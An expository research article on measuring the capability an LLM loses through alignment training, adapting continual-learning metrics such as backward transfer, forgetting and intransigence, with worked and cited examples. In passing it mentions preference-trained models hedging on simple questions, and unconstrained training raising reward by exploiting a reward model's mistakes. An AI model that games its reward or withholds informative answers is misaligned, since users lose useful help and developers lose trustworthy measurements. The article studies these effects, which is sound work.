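# Measuring capability loss in alignment fine-tuning with forgetting metrics from continual learning

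## Alignment training as a sequence of learning stages

Developers train a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, in stages. They first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and refuse dangerous requests. These later stages are called alignment training, or alignment fine-tuning. They can lower the model's scores on tasks it handled well before, such as translation or reading comprehension, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Continual learning, an older field, studies models that learn one task after another and tend to get worse at the earlier ones. Its researchers have measures for such losses and methods for reducing them. Both seem natural to apply to alignment training, but whether they work there depends on what each stage of training changes.

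### From pretraining to safety training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, largely text from the internet. It raises the probability that the model assigns to each next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. The resulting model continues text, which is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages, compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with executive orders, an internet gambling law and notes on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

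Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the training text is now good answers instead of web pages. Preference training also changes the objective, using judgements of which response is better. According to Lambert, it tunes whole responses, whereas SFT works token by token, and it also gives the model examples of what to avoid.

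InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its pretrained model GPT-3, is a well-documented early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts with example responses. Hired labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. In the last step the team used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on 31,000 further prompts to maximize the average of

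r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the model, and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that response, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the SFT model. The average of the logarithm of their ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so β controls how strongly training penalizes drift from the SFT model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later alternative, trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model.

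Safety training uses these same techniques on different data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful replies and mark the more harmful of two. Other crowdworkers marked the more helpful of two replies in ordinary conversations. A preference model trained mainly on one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other. Training on safety data can therefore work directly against what the model has just learned about being helpful.

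InstructGPT's alignment training took far less computation than pretraining. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second), while supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. Current pipelines have more stages. Lambert includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves performance in domains such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers also keep updating models after release, and Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning in Transition* that each round of updates may undo what earlier rounds established.

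### The alignment tax, 2021 to 2022

The term has a broad sense and a narrow one. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from an online alignment forum, uses the broad definition: any extra cost, in research or development or anything else, of making an AI system aligned when one could have built an unaligned one. The narrow sense covers only the capability that a model loses through alignment training, relative to a stated earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training). Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a difference:

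tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Φ is the score on a suite of general tests, and θ_pre and θ_safe are the weights before and after alignment. A positive tax means the score fell after alignment. Some researchers call a negative tax, where the score rose, an alignment bonus.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) looked for alignment taxes and bonuses before any preference training. They either gave the model a prompt showing how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant talks, or used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if such a prompt were always there. Large models lost no performance. Because a prompt changes no weights, a drop in score from adding one cannot be forgetting in the continual learning sense.

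The next year Ouyang and colleagues reported losses after preference training itself. They cared about the tax for reasons of adoption, since a technique that makes models worse at useful tasks gives developers a motive to skip it. Their scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt, make it possible to follow the losses by stage:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO |
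|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading with arithmetic, F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension, F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation, % correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another, % correct) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 |

The size of the tax depends heavily on which earlier checkpoint is used as the reference. On DROP, the model after PPO scores 14.5 points below GPT-3 but only 2.7 below the SFT model. On translation, most of the loss appears after PPO. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin et al., 2023) measures its taxes from the SFT checkpoint, so they are a different quantity from a tax measured from the pretrained model. The split between stages in the table is approximate, because the PPO runs started from separately trained SFT models with 10% pretraining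 data mixed in. RTE scores rose, and mixing pretraining text into the PPO stage as well reduced the losses on other tasks but did not remove them all.

Bai and colleagues then found that whether RLHF raised or lowered capability depended on model size. They applied RLHF to models of up to 52 billion parameters and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Small models scored much lower after RLHF. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher when the prompt contained no worked examples and about the same when it did. RLHF also made small models specialized in Python programming worse and large ones better.

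Bai and colleagues themselves give most of the reasons for caution here. They had collected their human feedback with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited the large models better. Their multiple-choice format tended to raise large models' scores and lower small ones'. On the programming test, a suitable prompt did slightly better than RLHF. They expected the size effect to be related to an earlier finding that larger networks forget less. That may be right, but it can't be the full explanation, because GPT-3 is more than three times the size of their largest model and still showed an alignment tax, including on HellaSwag, where the 52-billion-parameter model improved. The two teams used different training procedures and prompts, and the two papers don't show which difference mattered.

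Alignment training has also caused capability losses in models developed since 2022. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training can restore safe behavior in a model already trained to reason, but the model loses some of its reasoning ability.

### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen drew attention to it in 1989 in networks meant to model human memory. Hou and colleagues describe the standard setting, in which a model trains on tasks 1 to K in order, each with its own data distribution and loss (the error that training reduces). At step k, the model trains on task k with little or no access to the earlier data, but the aim is to keep the sum of expected losses over tasks 1 to k low.

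Forgetting happens because the tasks share weights. Let g_new be the gradient of the new task's loss, which points in the direction that raises that loss fastest, and let g_old be the same for an old task. A training step changes the weights by −ηg_new, where η is a small step size. To a first approximation, this changes the old loss by −η⟨g_old, g_new⟩, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the inner product is negative and the old loss rises. If training doesn't include the old data, the training loss doesn't reflect this increase.

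Freezing a model's weights would prevent all forgetting, but the model would learn nothing new. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) describes forgetting as one side of a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the retention of old ones. *A continual learning survey* (2019) sorts methods for reducing forgetting into three families, and *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (2025) uses much the same grouping. Replay methods keep some earlier data, or generate substitutes for it, and mix it into later training. Regularization methods add a penalty for moving the weights or outputs away from where earlier training left them. Parameter isolation methods reserve a separate part of the network for each task. The boundaries between families are a matter of judgment, and Hou and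 colleagues count methods that edit the gradient as a separate family.

### How far alignment training fits the pattern

Lin and colleagues call the alignment tax "inherently a catastrophic forgetting issue", and there are good reasons to agree. Alignment stages happen in sequence, update the same weights, and mostly run without the earlier data. In experiments on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, reward rose during RLHF while translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling. InstructGPT's training also included two classical remedies for forgetting, since its KL penalty is a form of regularization and its pretraining mix is a form of replay. However, common-sense scores in the OpenLLaMA runs rose before they fell, which would be unexpected if training only overwrote old abilities.

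The analogy with continual learning also predicts too much capability loss. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared nearly 30 models with their starting checkpoints and found far less forgetting than the continual-learning literature suggested. Part of the gap arises because researchers train models for forgetting experiments differently from how developers train them for release, and part comes from flaws in the analogy itself.

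In a classical experiment, the "old task" might be sorting images into ten classes, and a test set covers it fairly. Pretraining gives a model an open-ended range of abilities, and any list of benchmarks is a selection from that range. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model further on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and by 0.7% on a test of instruction following, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. Anyone who measured only the first two would have reported no forgetting. Averages within a single benchmark can mislead in a similar way. Harmon and colleagues argue that remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

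Developers often keep their pretraining data private, and *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) lists this among the main challenges of training a model in successive stages. Access to the data only partly solves the problem. Classical replay assumes tasks of similar size, so that keeping, say, a tenth of the old data is practical, but pretraining sets are far larger than alignment sets. When Lin and colleagues replayed four times as much pretraining text as they had RLHF data, they still covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining set.

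Alignment training also changes the objective, from predicting text to ranking responses. Most continual-learning research, as Sun and colleagues observe, assumes one kind of objective throughout, such as a series of classification tasks, and varies only the data. The change of objective undermines the baseline as well as the methods. In the classical setting, the score just after training on a task is a fair measure of what the model learned. But a pretrained model has trained on next-token prediction, never on the benchmark, and it may score badly because its answers ramble. Harmon and colleagues think that gains after instruction tuning probably reflect easier access to knowledge the model already had. If so, measuring the alignment tax from the pretrained model's score sets the baseline too low, and better access can mask real losses.

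The most serious problem for anyone using forgetting measures is that scores can fall while the ability stays intact. In InstructGPT's results, the SFT model loses nearly 12 points on DROP, but the loss disappears when the prompt includes four other passages with questions and answers. GPT-3 then scores 35.3 and the SFT model 35.9, so SFT had not erased the skill. The PPO model scores 27.8 with the same added passages, so its loss is harder to attribute to the prompt.

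Caution about answering can also lower a model's score without any loss of capability. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, about 75% of the largest PPO model's answers were both true and informative. Ouyang and colleagues then added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain. The share of true answers rose to 94%, but the share both true and informative fell to 59%, even though the model's weights were unchanged. Preference training can make such caution permanent. The team suspected that their models hedged on simple questions partly because labelers were told to reward humility. Bai and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning also narrows the range of a model's outputs, so the model may assign a low probability to every valid answer on a rigidly formatted test. Sun and colleagues base their entire method on gradient interference, but they say it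 is only one source of the alignment tax and list refusal calibration and benchmark sensitivity among the others.

Thede and colleagues respond by splitting the old abilities into what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions on matters such as format and tool use. Overwriting is a plausible cause mainly of losses in what the model can do under ideal prompting. Changes in default behavior are harder to score because some of them are intended. If a model used to explain how to make a weapon and now refuses, a forgetting metric records a loss, but the model's developers would count the change as a success.

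## Forgetting, backward transfer and intransigence: definitions and a worked example

Most forgetting measures summarize a single table of test scores. Continual-learning researchers designed them for models that start with random weights and learn clearly separate tasks, and an aligned language model fits neither description. Measuring an alignment tax this way therefore requires adapting the definitions, and the choice of adaptation can change the measured size of the tax and even its sign.

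### The accuracy matrix

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) sets out three of the measures and the table of accuracies, R, that they use. A model trains on T tasks in order, and after each task the experimenter tests it on all T, including those it has not trained on yet. R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, so each row is one checkpoint and each column follows one task through training. The diagonal entry R(j, j) is the accuracy on task j just after the model learned it.

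average accuracy = (1/T) Σ R(T, j), summing over all T tasks

backward transfer = (1/(T−1)) Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], summing over tasks 1 to T−1

forward transfer = (1/(T−1)) Σ [R(j−1, j) − b(j)], summing over tasks 2 to T

Here b(j) is the accuracy of a network with random weights on task j. Negative backward transfer means that later training lowered the scores on earlier tasks. Positive forward transfer means that earlier training improved the score on a task before the model was trained on any of that task's data.

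Average accuracy combines how well the model learned with how well it remembered. Rearranging the formulas gives

average accuracy = mean of the diagonal + ((T−1)/T) × backward transfer

One of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments shows why both parts matter. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each task's data, average accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes, the figures were 0.43 and −0.40. By the identity above, the average score just after learning a task was about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. The extra passes helped the network learn each task much better, but it then lost far more. Someone comparing only backward transfer would prefer the one-pass network and miss that it had learned less.

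Training a separate small network for each task prevents interference between tasks, so backward transfer was zero. But average accuracy was only 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the method Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed. They recommend using the transfer measures to choose between models with similar average accuracy, which is a more modest role than backward transfer often gets.

### Forgetting and intransigence

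Backward transfer depends on only two entries in each column, so it misses anything that happens in between. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, illustrate this with a model that trains on four tasks and scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on the first of them as training goes on. Backward transfer for that task is −0.2. But the second task had helped with the first, and the model later lost that improvement too. Their forgetting measure therefore starts from the best earlier score:

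forgetting of task j at checkpoint k = max over i < k of R(i, j) − R(k, j)

This gives 0.3 in the example. Forgetting on a task is negative when the current score is the best so far. The overall figure is the average over the k−1 earlier tasks.

Later papers often change this detail. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, include the final checkpoint in the maximum, so forgetting can't be negative. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on six tasks in a row and found forgetting of 3.42 points and backward transfer of −2.11. The 1.31-point gap is the average rise in earlier tasks' scores from just after the model learned each task to their peak. With their method added, forgetting was 1.50 and backward transfer was +0.38. A paper could truthfully report either number, but readers would conclude from the first that the model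 got worse at its earlier tasks and from the second that it improved.

A floor at zero also counts noise as forgetting. Even if no ability has changed, random error will push some scores up and others down, and a measure with a floor counts only the falls. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) uses such a floor and, for some metrics, also divides the drop in score by what the model gained when it trained on the task. Where that gain is unavailable, as it usually would be for pretrained abilities, the code uses the raw drop. Averaging the divided and raw drops would mix fractions with score points.

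A model with frozen weights would show no forgetting, so Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence, the failure to learn a new task:

intransigence on task k = R*(k) − R(k, k)

R*(k) is the accuracy on task k of a reference model trained on tasks 1 to k together. A model heavily penalized for changing its weights tends to have low forgetting and high intransigence. Intransigence is negative if a model trained on the tasks in sequence is more accurate on task k than the reference model.

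### Choosing a reference checkpoint

In the digit experiment each task has its own training set, so R(3, 3) shows what the model learned from the third one. A language model picks up history, French and arithmetic together during pretraining, and later stages may add to any of them. There is no separate mathematics stage, so the mathematics column has no "just learned" entry, and backward transfer in its original form can't be computed. The usual solution is to choose a reference checkpoint r and average the changes since then over M benchmarks:

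Δ(r, k) = (1/M) Σ [R(k, j) − R(r, j)]

The alignment tax at checkpoint k, relative to r, is −Δ(r, k). Forward transfer needs a similar change, because a language model with random weights can do almost nothing. In one of their two versions, Liu and colleagues replace b(j) with the starting model's score.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built the *TRACE* benchmark around this kind of difference. They trained five aligned chat models on eight datasets in sequence, using 5,000 examples from each. The tasks included classifying statements on monetary policy, simplifying German news articles and completing Python code. They then measured changes in general ability, instruction following and safety relative to the original chat model, averaging each over its own set of tests.

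Backward transfer measured only on the training tasks can miss losses on other tasks, as one of their results shows. Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained with some earlier data mixed in, had backward transfer of +2.6% on the eight datasets. Over the same training, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 26.08 to 3.03. GSM8K was not one of the eight datasets, so the backward transfer figure could not include this loss.

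TRACE uses a chat model as its reference, so its differences measure what further training takes away from an aligned model. Measuring the alignment tax would require using the pretrained model as the reference. TRACE's formula for backward transfer also divides by t, whereas Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divide by t−1, which makes the figure one eighth smaller after eight tasks. The paper defines its safety and instruction-following differences as changes in score but reports win rates, based on GPT-4's comparisons of the new model's answers with the old one's. Most of the safety comparisons were ties.

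Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, report two numbers, both relative to the model before training:

target gain = A(after, target task) − A(before, target task)

non-target drop = (1/M) Σ [A(before, task j) − A(after, task j)], summing over M other tasks

A is accuracy. In an alignment experiment, the target gain is the alignment gain and the non-target drop is the alignment tax. Reporting them separately prevents a large gain on the target from hiding losses elsewhere, but the drop is an average and can still hide losses on individual tasks. Which tasks count as targets depends on the experiment. Chen and colleagues trained for instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and included two safety tests among the non-target tasks.

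Some of what a model learns in alignment does have a "just learned" score. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that the model learned in SFT to give its name as ChatGLM when asked who it was, but described itself as "an AI assistant" after RLHF. This is forgetting in the classical sense, since one stage taught the answer and the next removed it.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured the same situation in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for harmlessness and helpfulness, one after the other, and tested both objectives after each stage. Accuracy is the share of response pairs for which training has strengthened the model's preference for the better response, compared with the original model, which scores 50% by construction. When they trained for harmlessness first, harmlessness accuracy fell from 67.0% to 61.4% after helpfulness training,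 a backward transfer of −5.6 points. In the opposite order, helpfulness accuracy fell from 66.1% to 55.4%, a backward transfer of −10.7 points. In both orders, the first objective still ended above its original level.

The second DPO stage used the model from the end of the first stage as the reference model in its training objective. Bhandari and colleagues still measured everything against the original model, so that scores from different stages would be comparable. The reference model for training and the reference checkpoint for measurement are separate choices, though papers often call both "the reference".

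Forward transfer varied just as much. Training only on instruction following raised honesty accuracy to 84.3% before any training on honesty, while harmlessness training lowered helpfulness to 38.1%.

### One model with three taxes

Suppose a developer tests a model on knowledge and mathematics after each stage and gets these invented scores:

| Checkpoint | Knowledge | Mathematics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
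| Base model | 65 | 40 | 52.5 |
| After SFT | 63 | 50 | 56.5 |
| After preference training | 62 | 44 | 53.0 |

The final model can then have any of three taxes:

| Measure for the final model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from the base model | −3 | +4 | +0.5 |
| Change from the SFT checkpoint | −1 | −6 | −3.5 |
| Forgetting from the best earlier score | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

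The alignment bonus is half a point relative to the base model, and the alignment tax is 3.5 points relative to the SFT checkpoint. Forgetting is 4.5 points.

All three are correct, but they measure different things. The change from the base model covers all of alignment training, so it is the natural choice for deciding whether alignment made the model less capable overall. However, a base model's rambling answers can set the baseline too low. The change from the SFT checkpoint isolates the effect of preference training. The changes at each stage add up to the change from the base model, so SFT's +4.0 and preference training's −3.5 give a total of +0.5.

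Forgetting doesn't add up in this way. It compares the final model with a score of 65 on knowledge and 50 on mathematics, but no single checkpoint had both scores. The forgetting figure can't show whether a better training run could reach both, or whether improving mathematics always lowers the knowledge score somewhat. Forgetting is also never smaller than the tax measured from any single earlier checkpoint, because it uses the best earlier score on each benchmark. Two research teams could report different alignment taxes for the same model only because one measured forgetting and the other measured changes from the base model.

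The same thing happens with real models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives scores after SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the 32-billion-parameter instruction model scored 23.7, 28.5 and 25.0 at these stages. The final model is 1.3 points better than the SFT checkpoint and 3.5 points worse than the DPO checkpoint. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 16.5, 20.7 and 14.1, so its final score was lower than both earlier ones.

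Averaged over three knowledge tests (MMLU, PopQA and GPQA), the larger model's final score is 3.5 points higher than after SFT and 1.3 points lower than after DPO. Forgetting is also 1.3 by Chaudhry and colleagues' definition, but 1.5 by Liu and colleagues' definition, which counts GPQA's improvement in the last stage as zero. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 74.4 to 93.4 over the three checkpoints, so adding a few mathematics tests to the average would eliminate the loss since DPO.

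The comparison doesn't include the base model, and "the SFT checkpoint" is ambiguous here. SFT for these instruction models started from a different Olmo model, which had already been through SFT on reasoning examples. A tax measured from the instruction model's SFT checkpoint therefore leaves out changes from either round of SFT.

Thede and colleagues found the opposite of the invented example. After SFT on legal data, their Llama models were 13.5% worse at instruction following than the released models they started from, but only 1.7% worse after a further stage of DPO. Someone who used the SFT checkpoint as the reference would conclude that DPO had improved instruction following by roughly 14%.

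### Benchmarks, weights and percentages

Choosing the reference checkpoint doesn't fix the number. In the invented example, let w be the weight on knowledge and 1−w the weight on mathematics. The change from the base model is then

−3w + 4(1−w) = 4 − 7w

The weighted mean change is negative whenever w, the weight on knowledge, is above 4/7, or about 57%. Weighting knowledge twice as heavily as mathematics therefore gives a small loss, while equal weights give a small gain. Few people set such weights deliberately. They average a list of benchmarks, so the weights depend on how many tests of each kind are on the list. If three knowledge tests each fell by 3 points and one mathematics test rose by 4, the mean change is −1.25.

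Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after plain sequential training show how much this can matter. The percentages follow from their scores:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change in points | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 46.56 | 46.43 | −0.13 | −0.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 26.08 | 3.49 | −22.59 | −86.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 40.23 | 30.11 | −10.12 | −25.2 |
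| TyDiQA (multilingual questions) | 23.47 | 33.23 | +9.76 | +41.6 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 70.55 | 77.89 | +7.34 | +10.4 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 76.22 | 76.50 | +0.28 | +0.4 |
| Mean | 47.19 | 44.61 | −2.58 | −9.9 |

The model lost most of its measured mathematical ability, but the average fell by only 2.58 points. Without GSM8K, the average would have risen by 1.43 points. The gain on TyDiQA helps offset the loss, and Wang and colleagues think it may come from the Chinese and German datasets in the training sequence. If so, the average combines a gain from recent training with a loss of earlier ability. Chen and colleagues avoid mixing gains and drops in this way.

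Averaging the six percentage changes in the last column gives −9.9%, but dividing the average change in points by the average starting score gives −5.5%. The first method gives more weight to benchmarks with low starting scores, which can even reverse the sign of the result. If knowledge falls from 80 to 74 and mathematics rises from 20 to 24, the mean change is −1 point, but the mean percentage change is +6.25%.

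In one pair of runs by Bhandari and colleagues, raw and relative losses rank forgetting differently. The runs trained for verbosity and coherence in both orders and measured the reward margin, which is how far training has widened the gap in log-probability between the better and worse response. Verbosity's margin fell by 0.273 when coherence training followed it, and coherence's fell by 0.205 when verbosity training followed. Verbosity lost more in raw terms, but its margin had started above 4 while coherence's was below 1, so verbosity lost 6.7% of its margin and coherence lost 22.2%.

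Changing the scoring rule can affect the result as much as changing the units. In another run, Bhandari and colleagues trained the model for helpfulness and then harmlessness. The average helpfulness margin rose from 0.622 to 1.230, but helpfulness accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. This can happen if a minority of pairs gained a great deal while many others fell below the original model's level. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer evidence of degradation. That seems right, since large margins on a few pairs can't make up for getting more preferences wrong, but it is a judgment about what the measure is for.

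Thede and colleagues use percentages so that they can compare 52 very different metrics. They sort the results into bands, from "minor" (a fall of 1% to 5%) to "catastrophic" (more than 20%). By these bands, the average in the table is a "moderate" loss and the GSM8K result is catastrophic. However, a score that starts at 5 counts as catastrophic after falling by little more than one point. The safest practice is to print the full matrix, so that readers can apply their own reference and weights. Each entry is still a net result, so Harmon and colleagues separately count the questions a model lost and those it gained.

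### Intransigence as alignment gain given up

Any method that reduces the alignment tax might do so by weakening the alignment. Intransigence measures this cost, but its reference model needs translating. Chaudhry and colleagues train theirs on all the data so far, which for a language model would mean repeating pretraining together with alignment. They allow for an approximation where the ideal reference is too expensive. The obvious one is the same alignment training without the mitigation:

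intransigence = alignment gain without the mitigation − alignment gain with it

To continue the invented example, suppose the SFT checkpoint scores 50 on an alignment measure and ordinary preference training raises this to 70. The developer then repeats the run with a stronger penalty on drift, and the new model scores 64 on alignment, 63 on knowledge and 48 on mathematics. Its tax relative to the SFT checkpoint is 1.0 instead of 3.5, and its intransigence is 6. The stronger penalty has therefore recovered 2.5 points of capability but lost 6 points of alignment. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the value of a point on each scale, and comparing the penalty with other methods requires results from more than one penalty strength.

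Intransigence measured in points doesn't depend on the reference checkpoint, because the starting score appears in both gains and cancels. This is an advantage over the tax, but it disappears if one instead reports the share of the gain that the penalized run keeps. Measured from the SFT checkpoint, that run keeps 14 of 20 points, or 70%. Measured from a base model that scored 20 on alignment, the same run would keep 44 of 50 points, or 88%.

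Measured intransigence depends on how good the unmitigated run was. A badly chosen learning rate would lower that run's alignment score, so any mitigation would seem to reduce alignment only a little. The opposite error can occur if alignment is measured with the reward model used in training. Unconstrained training may raise the reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, and a mitigation that prevents this would look intransigent. Using a separate judge of alignment reduces this problem.

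When Thede and colleagues test ways to reduce forgetting, they similarly score each model's performance on legal tasks relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Bhandari and colleagues' two training orders also allow a rough estimate, though they didn't compute one. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.1% when the model trained on it first and 57.8% when it came after harmlessness. Accuracy on harmlessness was 67.0% when it came first and 59.7% when it came second. Earlier alignment therefore seems to have lowered later accuracy by 8.3 points for helpfulness and 7.3 for harmlessness. These drops are close in size to the losses on the first objective, and a study that measured only forgetting would have missed them.

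### Repeated rounds of preference training

Developers often collect new preference data from their latest model, retrain the reward model and run preference training again. Hou and colleagues argue that forgetting should be measured over the whole sequence of stages, not a single fine-tuning step. Meta's experience with Llama 2 supports this. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that in the third round of RLHF, the company trained only on samples from the second-round model, and the result was worse at writing rhyming lines than earlier versions. In later rounds, Meta added the best samples from all earlier rounds. Its researchers had noticed the problem by reading the model's output, and a standard set of benchmarks would not have tested rhyming.

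A matrix for repeated rounds needs one row per round, with the same tests, prompts and scoring throughout. It also needs two reference checkpoints, the one from the previous round and the model before the first round. Suppose each round lowers the score on some benchmark by half a point, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so comparing consecutive rounds will rarely detect the loss. After ten rounds the total loss is 5 points, which a comparison with the model before the first round should show clearly. Comparing with the previous round is still useful for finding where a sudden loss occurred.

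The best earlier score tends to overstate ability more as rounds accumulate. If ability never changes and the errors are independent, the highest of ten earlier scores will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value, so there will appear to be about 1.5 points of forgetting when there was none. With three earlier scores, the false loss is about 0.85 points. Repeating each test and averaging the results reduces the error, and using a fixed reference checkpoint avoids this bias.

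Alignment gain has to be measured with a fixed judge or a fixed set of human comparisons, because each round has a new reward model and rewards from different rounds aren't on one scale. Anything an earlier round deliberately taught, such as ChatGLM's name, should have its own column. Repeated rounds are easier to study than pretraining in one way, because the developer still has all the preference data. A single run on the pooled data from every round would produce a model close to the jointly trained reference that Chaudhry and colleagues had in mind. It would also help to show whether a loss came from training in rounds or from the total amount of preference training.

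*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RLHF* (2026), a paper on the open repository Zenodo, proposes a study of this kind on an open base model, with separate tests for different capabilities. It offers a protocol but no experimental results, so it is not evidence that losses build up from round to round. Some of the five gaps it lists in earlier research are narrower than it suggests. Lin and colleagues had already compared forgetting across three RLHF algorithms, and Thede and colleagues break losses down by capability. But its main criticism, that most measurements of the alignment tax cover a single round, is fair. Bhandari and colleagues come closer than most with two stages of DPO, but the stages had different objectives, and a developer who repeats RLHF usually trains for much the same thing each time.

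## Question-by-question comparisons of released models

A benchmark score is an average over questions, so two checkpoints can have the same score and get different questions right. A model that scores 70% both before and after alignment training may have kept every correct answer, or it may have gone from right to wrong on as many as 30% of the questions and from wrong to right on another 30%. In the Olmo 3 results, the larger model's PopQA score fell from 28.5 to 25.0 during the last stage of training. At least 3.5% of the questions must have gone from right to wrong, but the share could be as high as 28.5%, which is every question the model had answered correctly before that stage.

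Harmon and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each released model's answers to the same questions before and after a stage of training.

### Four outcomes for each question

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before training** | retained | lost |
| **Wrong before training** | gained | still wrong |

Item-level forgetting, F, is the number of lost questions divided by the total, N. Item-level backward transfer, BT, is the number of gained questions divided by N. Accuracy before training is (retained + lost)/N and accuracy afterwards is (retained + gained)/N, so

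change in accuracy = BT − F

The alignment tax on a benchmark is therefore F − BT. A tax of 2 points could mean the model lost 2% of the questions and gained none, or lost 12% and gained 10%. The net figure is still the right one for a developer who wants to know whether the model became less capable overall. The separate counts matter more to someone who relies on the model for particular kinds of question, and Harmon and colleagues give legal and medical work as examples.

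Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) had already tracked individual examples in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. They recorded a "forgetting event" whenever a network went from classifying a training example correctly to misclassifying it. The networks forgot some examples often and others never. Each network was learning only one task, so some turnover is normal in training even without a new task.

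Kim, Bae and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization*, studied image classifiers that learn classes in stages. They argued that a fall in accuracy can look like forgetting when it isn't. A network trained only on class A can't confuse it with class B, but once it is trained on B, its accuracy on A may drop because the two look alike. They therefore compare the classifier with a reference model trained on all the classes at once. Of the old-class images that the reference model places among the old classes, forgetting is the share that the classifier trained in stages places among the new ones. Language model developers rarely have such a reference model, and Harmon and colleagues use the model's own earlier answers instead.

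### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a lucky guess that later becomes an unlucky one looks like a lost question. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. Every lucky guess then comes with k−1 wrong ones on average. If a is accuracy, the share of questions that the model got right by luck is

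x = (1 − a)/(k − 1)

They estimate the losses due to chance as the share of lucky guesses before training times the share of wrong answers after it:

F_chance = (1 − a_before)(1 − a_after)/(k − 1)

The chance term for gained questions is the same expression. This term is subtracted from both F and BT, and any negative result is replaced with zero. Because both are reduced by the same amount, the corrected figures still differ by exactly the change in accuracy, unless a negative result was replaced.

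The October 2025 preprint illustrates the correction with a model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 70% on a test with four options. It gives raw forgetting as 10% and corrected forgetting as "only about 6%". But the formula's chance term is 0.2 × 0.3/3 = 0.02, or 2 points, so corrected forgetting should be 8%. The version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 still has 6%. The example also doesn't fit the guessing model very well. If the model lost 10% of the questions and its accuracy fell by 10 points, it gained no new correct answers. A model that guesses should gain some by luck.

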